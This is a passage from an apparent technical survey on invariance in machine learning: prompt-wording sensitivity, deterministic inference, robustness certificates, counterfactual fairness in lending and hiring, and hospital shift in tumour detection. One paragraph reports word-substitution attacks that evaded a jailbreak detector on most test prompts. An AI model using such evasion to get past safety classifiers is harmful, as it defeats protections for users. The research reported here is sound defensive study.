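Another experiment added an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details reduced the accuracy of every model tested, in one case by more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute this to models matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The experiment shows that irrelevant details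 changed the answers of 2024 models, but it is weaker evidence about how the models reached those answers.

### Errors made by the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. One common method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would write. Another searches the reply for an exact string. Both can mark a correct answer wrong because its form is unexpected.

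The team gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and scored the replies both with the conventional rules and with another language model as judge. Given the question, the judge labelled whether the reply meant the same as the reference answer. Under the conventional rules, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

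Rankings also became more consistent across templates. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the MATH collection, the conventional rules already recognised equivalent expressions, and the correlation was about 0.96 with either method. Fair marking therefore doesn't require a language model if the rules are good enough.

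The average can stay stable even when results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each collection, with every question put in all 12 templates. The table shows how often a model was right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12.

| Collection | Model | Questions with the same mark in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
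| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But on ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong even though Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly moved. These switches affect a person who asks one question, even if the average is what matters for comparing models. The table may also understate how often answers change, because it marks two different wrong answers the same.

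Rigid scoring explains much of the earlier variation in averages, but if a company's software extracts answers with the same rigid rules, the failures are still failures of the whole system. The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, and models released since then may vary less.

### The same prompt sent twice

Some switches may have nothing to do with wording. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. Hua and colleagues used this setting to make their results deterministic, but on most servers replies to the same prompt can still vary at temperature zero.

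In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the nondeterminism to the way servers group requests. The lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results were identical to the last bit. This counted against a common explanation, that the processor runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order.

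The main cause is batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together:

1. The server combines a user's prompt with whatever other requests have arrived, so the batch size depends on traffic.
2. The batch size affects how the server's kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on the chip, split long sums into blocks.
3. A different split adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.
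4. If two candidate words are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide which one the model picks. Every later word depends on that choice, so the replies can then diverge.

A computer that keeps three significant digits illustrates the third step. Adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. If the computer splits the sum into two blocks of two numbers, the first gives 100 and the second 0.8, and their total rounds to 101.

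Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes such kernels for three operations: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from different words), and a step that rescales the numbers between layers. In its test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies with the original kernels, but all the replies were identical with the new ones. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on one task.

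Willison (2025) quotes the lab as saying that servers without graphics processors have the same problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the new kernels.

This invariance holds for any weights because it follows from the order of the calculations. It covers one prompt on one combination of hardware and software, and it does not make the model less sensitive to rewording.

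### What a proof can cover

Proving that a model is invariant to wording requires a defined set of rewordings. If the set is small, testing every rewording can prove it. On a batch-invariant server at temperature zero, 24 runs show whether a model gives the same answer to one four-option question in every order. On a server that isn't batch-invariant, an order that passed today could fail tomorrow. The developer can also build in the invariance by averaging the probability of each option's text over all 24 orders. Like the average over quarter turns, this gives the same result for every starting order, apart from rounding, but it takes 24 times the computation.

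Word substitutions quickly produce too many versions of a sentence to test. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. For each word, a verifier can draw a box around the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, then carry the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic, as it would for an image. Robin Jia and colleagues published certificates for word substitutions in 2019. The value of such a proof depends on whether the listed substitutes fit the sentence. For example, "pale" can replace "light" in "a light colour" but not in "a light suitcase".

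#### A certificate around the embeddings

Another approach is to let every number in every embedding move by up to δ, without asking which words the new embeddings represent. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, proves a result of this kind for a small linear classifier that labels comments as toxic or safe. It reads one word at a time and updates an internal state h:

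hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B uₜ,

where uₜ is the embedding of word t, and A and B are matrices of learned weights. Let wₜ be the furthest that any number in the state can move after t words. Each new word carries over part of the earlier uncertainty and adds some of its own, so

wₜ ≤ ‖A‖ wₜ₋₁ + δ‖B‖,

where ‖A‖ is the largest row total in A after replacing every weight by its absolute value, and ‖B‖ is the same quantity for B. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the uncertainty never exceeds δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖), however long the text. With ‖A‖ = 0.5 and δ‖B‖ = 0.1, for instance, the bound goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and never passes 0.2. With ‖A‖ = 1.1, it reaches about 445 after 64 words, which is useless for a proof.

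Thapliyal therefore added a training penalty that pushes ‖A‖ below 1. The penalty raised the share of correctly classified comments that had a certificate from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 26% at δ = 0.001.

These distances correspond to tiny changes in wording. A typical typing error moves a word's embedding by more than 0.0001, and a distance of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms. Thapliyal warns that this comparison is informal, because replacing a word changes one embedding a lot, while the certificate lets all of them change a little. The certificate also covers only texts with the same number of words as the original, so it excludes paraphrases that add or remove a word.

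The paper also describes a larger, nonlinear detector for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content. The proof does not cover this detector. In tests, an attack that made small changes to the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts never changed the detector's decision. This stability did not extend to changes in wording. An attack that replaced words evaded the detector on 93% of 30 plainly worded requests, and on all of them when the attacker could see the weights.

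A simpler classifier, which averages the embeddings and applies one set of weights v, detected harmful prompts at least as well as this approach. Thapliyal presents certification as the advantage of this approach, but the simpler classifier is easy to certify too. Moving every embedding by at most δ changes the classifier's score by at most δ Σ|vᵢ|, so the label cannot flip if the score is further than that from the threshold.

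#### All paraphrases

No certificate covers "all paraphrases", because the phrase has no agreed formal definition. A definition would need a rule for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, which can be as hard as answering them. Tramèr and colleagues found the same difficulty with images, where a perfect measure of similarity would already solve the classification task. Sclar's grammar avoids the problem by keeping the wording unchanged, so it covers no paraphrases.

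### Reporting a result

A test over several wordings produces a grid of marks. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 otherwise. With n questions, the accuracy in wording j is Aⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ c(i, j). A useful report gives four numbers:

- the mean of Aⱼ over all the wordings
- the lowest Aⱼ, which is the accuracy in the worst wording
- the spread, max Aⱼ − min Aⱼ
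- the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ c(i, j)

The last number is robust accuracy, applied to wordings instead of rotations. It can differ sharply from the others. Suppose a model is asked ten questions, each in three wordings, and makes one mistake per wording, each on a different question. Its mean and worst accuracy are both 90% and its spread is zero, but it answers only seven of the ten questions correctly in all three wordings, so its robust accuracy is 70%.

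Every summary measure except the mean tends to look worse as the tester adds wordings. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Testers should therefore report how many wordings they used and how they chose them. Testing many formats need not take much computation. For a task with 320 formats and 2,500 examples, Sclar and colleagues could estimate the spread to within two points with 5% of the possible runs by concentrating on the formats that looked best or worst.

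The tester should also state the scoring rule and send some prompts several times unchanged. If 3% of answers change between identical prompts and 5% change between paraphrases, rewording accounts for only about two of the five percentage points. The prompts should resemble those users write, partly because one that looks like a benchmark question may reveal that it is a test.

According to *POSIX* (2024), the documents announcing widely used models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues accept that testing a single format can be enough for a developer whose system always uses that format. Users of a public chatbot write their own prompts, so the format is not fixed.

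## Changing a protected attribute in lending, hiring and text classification

A model that screens loan or job applications should make the same decision whatever the applicant's sex or race. Anti-discrimination law protects such attributes. The obvious test is to change one of them in an application and see whether the decision changes. Unlike a typing error or the layout of a prompt, sex and race can affect many other facts about a person, such as job history, income and address, so the tester has to decide whether to change those too.

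### A lender that ignores the applicant's sex

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least five years of unbroken employment. The application form has a column for sex, but the model never reads it. Suppose also that career breaks leave every woman in this population with three fewer years than she would have had as a man. If a is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and u is the number of years without such breaks, the number on the form is

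v = u − 3a.

Anna has v = 4, so the lender turns her down. A swap test changes the column from "female" to "male" and keeps v at four years, and the result is still a refusal. The model passes this test for every applicant because the column is not one of its inputs.

A counterfactual test asks what the lender would have decided if Anna had been a man. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, describe the three steps of such a calculation:

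1. Infer the hidden factors from the known facts. Here u = 4 + 3 = 7.
2. Change the attribute by setting a to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Now v = 7, and the lender approves the loan.

The model passes the swap test but fails the counterfactual test because years of employment act as a proxy for sex. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) gives postcodes as an example of a proxy for race and first names as an example of a proxy for gender.

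Three definitions of fairness apply to this example:

- Attribute-flip invariance requires f(x) = f(x′) for any two applications that differ only in the protected column.
- Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar treatment for similar people. An expert chooses a distance between people that suits the task, and this distance limits how much their outcomes may differ.
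- Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires the same prediction for the actual person and for the counterfactual one.

Under individual fairness, Anna's case depends on how the distance between applicants is measured. If the measure uses the years on the form, her closest male match has four years, and the lender turns him down too. If it first adds three years to every woman's total, her closest male match has seven years and gets the loan.

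Researchers use these names inconsistently. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) and *FairQuant* (2024) call attribute-flip invariance "individual fairness", while Urban's team calls it "causal fairness". A model certified for "individual fairness" can therefore still treat Anna as this lender does.

The lender could fix the model by approving anyone with v + 3a ≥ 5. Anna would then get the loan in both the actual and the counterfactual case. But the fixed model uses the column for sex and fails the swap test, since it would refuse a man with four years.

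The repair also assumes that breaks reduce every woman's total by exactly three years. If they instead took two years from some women and three from others, a woman with four years might have had six or seven as a man, and a woman with five might have had seven or eight. Because both might have had seven, all these people must get the same decision. The same argument applies to women with six years, seven years and so on, so the lender would have to approve everyone or no one.

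*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves a general version for discrete variables. For almost all causal models of this kind, a predictor that meets the counterfactual standard uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects all of them, only a constant predictor meets the standard.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, extend the idea to any attribute Z that should not influence a prediction. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

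f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. If Z is a protected attribute, this is counterfactual fairness. Z can also be the genre of a film. A model that predicts star ratings from reviews should not change its prediction when "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, becomes "Hugh Grant", a romance actor.

A program can rotate an image by a quarter turn, but no program can compute what a reviewer would have written about a film in another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of the invariance that appear in ordinary data. These consequences depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label, and on how Z and the label came to be associated.

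| Causal structure | Example | Condition implied by invariance |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | A reviewer's opinion shapes the review | Among examples with the same label, f(X) is independent of Z |
| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and book buyers both write more cheerfully and vote more generously | f(X) is independent of Z |
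| The text causes the label, and the choice of examples links Z to the label | The data set includes a review only if its tone and votes meet some rule | Among examples with the same label, f(X) is independent of Z |

The third row also requires the assumption that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the part of the text unaffected by Z would be enough to predict the label if the association were absent.

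In lending, demographic parity (plain independence) means equal approval rates for men and women. Equalized odds (independence given the label) requires equal approval rates for men and women both among applicants who would repay and among those who would not.

Applying the wrong condition can penalise a good model. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are of romantic comedies and half are of horror films, and that 80% of the comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews are positive. A perfect classifier satisfies the condition in the first row, but it labels twice as many comedy reviews as horror reviews positive, so its predictions are not independent of genre. Forcing it to label the same share of each genre positive would make at least 20% of its predictions wrong.

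In the helpfulness example, by contrast, some cheerful reviews have many votes because their readers are generous, so among reviews with the same label, the cheerful ones may have weaker content. A classifier that uses only the content would then give them lower scores and fail the condition in the first row, even though it ignores cheerfulness.

The causal direction between text and label is often debatable. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a writer may start with an opinion and choose words to express it, while an annotator starts with the words and infers a label. The same data set can fit either description, so the developer has to justify which one they use.

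#### Independence without invariance

A model can satisfy the right independence condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the condition compares groups and the invariance concerns each person. For example, a lender could toss a fair coin for each applicant, approving only women on heads and only men on tails. It would approve about half of each group, so its decisions would be independent of sex. But with the same coin toss, changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

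Fawkes and Evans use the same construction and prove that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often a yes-or-no prediction would stay the same if the protected attribute changed, though the approval rate can. In their simplest case, the decision depends only on the attribute and chance. If both groups have an approval rate of p, the share of decisions that would stay the same is between |1 − 2p| and 1. This means the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100% when the approval rate is 50%, but must be at least 80% when the approval rate is 90%.

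Veitch and colleagues add that the data may lack some values of Z, or the causal graph may omit a common cause of Z and the text. Quinzan and colleagues prove that an independence condition can be enough for a weaker form of invariance, which compares distributions of outcomes. Their proof assumes that the causal graph is known and that the hidden factors can be recovered exactly from the observed variables, as in the calculation of Anna's u.

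#### Experiments with reviews

To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for the two values of Z. The penalty was either marginal, comparing all examples, or conditional, comparing only examples with the same label.

In one experiment, the model predicted ratings from Amazon clothing reviews. A random value of Z determined whether common words such as "the" appeared normally or as made-up tokens like "thexxxxx". The label causes the text, so in theory the conditional penalty is the better choice. With this penalty, switching Z changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, and the penalty had little effect on accuracy. With the marginal penalty, switching Z changed at least 2.8% of them, and making the penalty strong enough to improve invariance reduced accuracy.

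The team also used real differences in sentiment as Z and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones, and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions more stable. When the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty.

A penalty can also be too strong. When the task was to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, but at the highest strengths the model gave every pair the same answer.

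#### Accuracy after a shift

Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about predictions in a new domain. It assumes that the training and target distributions share a causal graph, that each label is equally common in both, and that they differ only in the hidden common cause or in how examples enter the data. The loss must be squared error or cross-entropy, two standard measures of prediction error. One of these conditions must also hold:

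- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association with Z is purely spurious, and it comes only from the selection of examples.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes only from a common cause U. The label must also have the form Y = g(X⊥) + h(U) + noise, where X⊥ is the part of the text that Z does not affect and the noise averages zero for any X⊥.

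Under these assumptions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in the training domain also has the lowest expected loss among invariant predictors in the target domain. A predictor that is not invariant may still do better. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more useful reviews, but a predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm cannot use this information, even if it would help in every domain.

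The experiments agreed with the theory. The label matched the sentiment 30% of the time in the training data and 80% of the time in the shifted test data. On the shifted data, the unpenalised model for helpfulness did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty were more accurate there but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

### Proofs for every applicant

For small networks that take tabular data, a verifier can try to prove attribute-flip invariance for every permitted combination of input values. This is harder than proving local robustness because neither of the two inputs being compared is fixed in advance.

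Urban and colleagues explain the idea with a model that refuses loans above 10,000 to people over 60 and approves all others. The verifier finds the sets of refused and approved applications, then drops age from both. Amounts above 10,000 remain in both sets, so two people of different ages who request the same large loan can get different decisions.

Their tool, Libra, splits the input domain into parts and looks for such overlaps in each. It can also treat proxies as protected. If the lender in the first example marked years of employment as protected, Libra would report the difference that the swap test missed.

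The team tested Libra on networks for German credit data with 17 inputs and 20 hidden units. They first copied the same applicants into every age group, so that age had no effect on the labels. Even after training on this balanced data, the median network treated people differently by age in about 6.7% of the input domain for loans above 1,000 euros. The figure rose to about 23% when they added bias against older borrowers.

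The analysis becomes much harder as networks grow. On US census data, with a 13-hour limit, Libra covered the entire input domain for a network with 10 hidden units but at most 37% for one with 40. In another experiment, it ran out of time on half the domain for a network with 1,280 units, though it covered more than 99.9% of a region that made up 0.009% of the domain. A developer may therefore be able to certify a large network for a narrow group of applicants.

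Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, gives two copies of the network to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for inputs x and x′ that differ only in the protected attribute but lead to different decisions. To make the search easier, Fairify divides the domain into parts and, for each part, removes the hidden units that stay inactive throughout it.

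The evaluation of Fairify covered 25 networks with 10 to 318 units, trained on bank marketing, German credit and US census data. Without Fairify, the solver reached a verdict on only one network in 30 hours. With it, the solver reached verdicts on 19 networks within half an hour each, and on three of the remaining six when the limit was raised to an hour and the input domain was divided into smaller parts. All 22 verdicts were counterexamples, so no network was proved fair over its whole domain.

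A proof that covers only part of the domain can still be useful. For a credit network with 24 units, Fairify proved the property in 199 of 201 parts of the domain and found counterexamples in the other two. Some of its proofs apply only to a simplified network without certain units that are almost always inactive, so those guarantees hold only if the developer deploys the simplified version.

A counterexample may also describe a very unusual person. In one pair that Fairify found, both people were 89 years old and worked 59 hours a week. Unless the user supplies a realistic distribution, Libra's percentages weight such combinations the same as common ones, so they don't estimate how many real applicants face different treatment.

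Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, come closer to Dwork's definition. For a chosen distance d, they bound the largest change in output between any two similar people:

δ_max = max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

They learn the distance from data, so it can account for features that correlate with sex or race. Their main tests covered networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units, trained on four data sets about income, payment defaults, credit risk and crime. Although the networks did not receive the sensitive columns, the bounds on the change in predicted probability exceeded 0.5 at ε = 0.25, enough to put two similar people in different classes.

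*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that verification does not make a model fairer. Benussi and colleagues therefore also penalised differences in the model's outputs for similar people during training. For networks with more than one hidden layer, this made the bound on average about 79,000 times smaller than omitting the sensitive columns did. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose slightly, so the networks had not become fair by giving everyone the same answer. Training took about three hours per network, even though none had more than two hidden layers.

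### Name swaps in hiring

A résumé usually doesn't state the applicant's race or sex, so an auditor changes the name. Economists first used this method on human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Audits of language models have found differences in both directions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that résumé-ranking models mostly favoured names associated with white people. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that chat models favoured Black and female candidates once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. The two audits used different models and tasks, so neither result can be generalised to all AI hiring.

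Swapping a name also changes the wording, which can alter a model's answer for reasons unrelated to race or sex. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises attributing every difference to the swapped attribute, and uses paraphrases as a baseline. In the CheckList tests, Google's sentiment service changed its predictions slightly more often when testers replaced neutral words than when they changed a person's name. Without that comparison, the results would have looked like strong evidence that the service was sensitive to names.

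Auditors also need to check the direction of the changes. Suppose 80 of 1,000 hiring recommendations change after a name swap, and 80 change after a paraphrase. If 75 of the 80 changes from name swaps favoured the same group, the names probably had a systematic effect, even though the two rates are equal. If 40 favoured each group, the average gap would be zero, although 80 applicants would still have received a different recommendation under another name.

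### Statistical certificates of bias

Large language models are beyond the reach of the proofs for small networks, but an auditor can bound how often a swap produces biased replies. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024) proposed certificates of this type. *Lumos* (2025), which presents a programming language for certifying language-model systems, includes an example with the following steps:

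1. Build a prefix by inserting randomly chosen pieces of text between fixed ones.
2. Put this prefix before two prompts that ask the model to complete a sentence about loving one's work, once for a male engineer and once for a female engineer.
3. Have a judge compare the two replies and give a yes-or-no verdict on bias.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate.

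The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If k of n pairs show bias, the lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more biased pairs is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. For 20 biased pairs in 1,000, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. With no biased pairs, the upper end is about 0.37%, slightly higher than the 0.3% from the 3/n rule, because the interval splits its 5% error between the two ends.

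The calculation assumes independent samples and bounds the rate of the judge's verdicts, including mistaken ones. Only the prefix varies in this example, so the certificate covers only male and female engineers in one sentence, with prefixes generated by one random procedure. A company that screens nurses would need to define a distribution of realistic résumés and job advertisements, then draw a new sample from it.

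## Tumour detection in hospitals the model has not seen

A model that finds tumours in tissue images should give the same answer whichever hospital prepared the slide. Hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so the same tissue would look different at each one. The transformation T would turn one hospital's image into the image another hospital would have made of the same tissue. As with counterfactual invariance, nobody can compute T, and the usual data don't contain images of the same tissue from two hospitals. Researchers therefore train a model on images from some hospitals and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy at other hospitals.

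### Five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals, made for a competition on detecting the spread of breast cancer. The competition's training and test data both included slides from all five hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of ten benchmarks for distribution shifts that occur in practice, divides the slides by hospital instead. Its version of Camelyon17 cuts 50 slides into 455,954 patches, each 96 pixels wide, and the model must decide whether the central square of a patch contains any tumour. In each split, half the patches do, so random guessing is 50% accurate.

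| Part | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| Held-out data from known hospitals | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| Validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| Test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

The held-out patches come from the slides used in training, so they measure accuracy on new parts of familiar slides, not on new patients.

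Koh and colleagues trained a 121-layer convolutional network ten times, each with a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Average accuracy was 93.2% at the known hospitals (with a standard deviation between runs of 5.2 percentage points), 84.9% at the fourth (3.1 points) and 70.3% at the fifth (6.4 points).

These figures are now out of date, but the drop is easy to reproduce. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrains the same kind of network and reports 96.6% at the known hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen ones.

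The drop is probably larger than usual, because Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for having the most distinctive-looking patches and included a data set in WILDS only if the shift reduced accuracy substantially. To check whether the fifth hospital's images were simply harder, they moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, recovering about half of the lost accuracy.

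The slides from these hospitals differ mainly in their staining. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that closed the performance gap on a similar data set by augmenting the training images with varied stain colours. This method works only if the developer knows which difference to imitate.

### Pathology foundation models

Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many tissue images, and reuse its internal features for particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from the features than the tissue source or the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the accuracy of those predictions as 93 to 99% for nine of the ten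 models.

Features that reveal the hospital are harmless if the final classifier doesn't use them, but de Jong and colleagues traced errors in classifying cancer types to images of other classes from the same centre. They introduced a Robustness Index, which compares the influence of biology on the features with that of the centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, which means that biology influenced its features more than the centre did.

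*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later study of 20 foundation models by Kömen and colleagues. The models' robustness scores, which are not comparable with de Jong's, ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Kömen's team then standardised the stain colours and corrected the features for differences between centres, but accuracy still dropped from one centre to another.

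*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten pathology foundation models to make them less sensitive to which centre an image comes from, and evaluates them on images from 34 centres. None of the robustness scores for foundation models can be compared with the 70.3% from WILDS, because they describe a model's features, not how often it misses a tumour. A foundation model may be far more accurate than the older network at a new hospital and still depend on the stain.

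### Equal scores on held-out data

Suppose tumour patches in the training hospitals have both crowded cells and a darker stain. One model relies on the cells and another on the stain, and both score 95% on held-out patches. At a new hospital with a paler stain, only the model that relies on the cells still works. Testing on more held-out patches from the training hospitals would not show which model relies on the cells.

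D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave differently on other data, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which one the developer gets.

Models can also fail because the training data reward the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink improved accuracy on the training distribution, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. When the cause is underspecification instead, some seeds give a better model than others. To tell the two causes apart, the team trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and compared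 the spread of scores on held-out data with the spread on stress tests.

#### Eyes and skin

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They used training images from the United States and India, then tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set.

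The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and results vary more in small samples. Even in a statistical test that allowed for this, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The probabilities predicted by two copies of the model also closely matched the actual frequency of disease on each of the four familiar cameras, but differed clearly from it on the new one.

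The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise was unlikely to explain the extra variation for one skin type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but could plausibly explain it for another, with 437 (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

#### Damaged photographs

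The clearest results come from ImageNet. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet50 and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on another big collection of images. They tested both networks on ordinary photographs and on versions with severe simulated damage. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
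| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ by about 11 points on pixelated images. On ordinary images, the same copies would be within half a point of each other. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Pre-training on more data made BiT much more accurate on damaged images, but the copies still differed.

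*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) argues that accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data. Both findings can be true, because across models ranging from poor to excellent, the better ones may also do better after a shift, even if models with the same held-out score perform differently after it.

Accuracy on Camelyon17 varied between runs almost as much at the known hospitals as at the fifth, so it is not a clean case of underspecification. Across eight of the WILDS data sets, the average standard deviation was 2.0 points before the shift and 2.6 after it. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on several domains, and choosing models by their performance on a separate unseen domain, may have limited the variation after the shift. This was not enough for Camelyon17, where some runs did well at every hospital but the researchers could not reliably identify them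 from the training and validation data.

### Features that mean the same in every hospital

If the stain predicts tumours well in one hospital and poorly in another, the difference suggests that the stain is unreliable. A developer who pools all the images loses this information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) keeps the sources separate and calls each one an environment. Its method (IRM) looks for features for which the best predictor is the same in every environment.

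Let Φ turn an image into features, let w turn the features into a prediction, and let Rᵉ be the average loss in hospital e. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible predictor from Φ in every training hospital e.

For the usual losses, the condition means that the average label for a given feature value is the same in every hospital. If 70% of patches with a certain feature value contain a tumour in one hospital, 70% must do so in the others. Unlike f(T(x)) = f(x), this condition concerns the relation between features and labels, so a developer can check it without paired images.

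Solving this problem exactly is impractical, because every change to Φ requires finding the best w again in each hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a version called IRMv1, in which Φ gives the prediction directly and w is just a number, fixed at 1:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that hospital. The weight λ determines how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

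#### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, which they coloured red or green:

1. Give each image the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels, so that the shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time.
3. Choose the colour so that it predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

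Ordinary training favours colour, since it is the better predictor in both training environments. To see why IRM does not, write the label, shape and colour as +1 or −1 and take the loss to be half the squared error. Suppose the model outputs c times one of the two signals. The derivative in the penalty is then

c(c − m),

where m is the average product of the signal and the label. For colour, m is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in one environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the other. No c except zero makes the derivative vanish in both. For shape, m is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 removes the penalty entirely.

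| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
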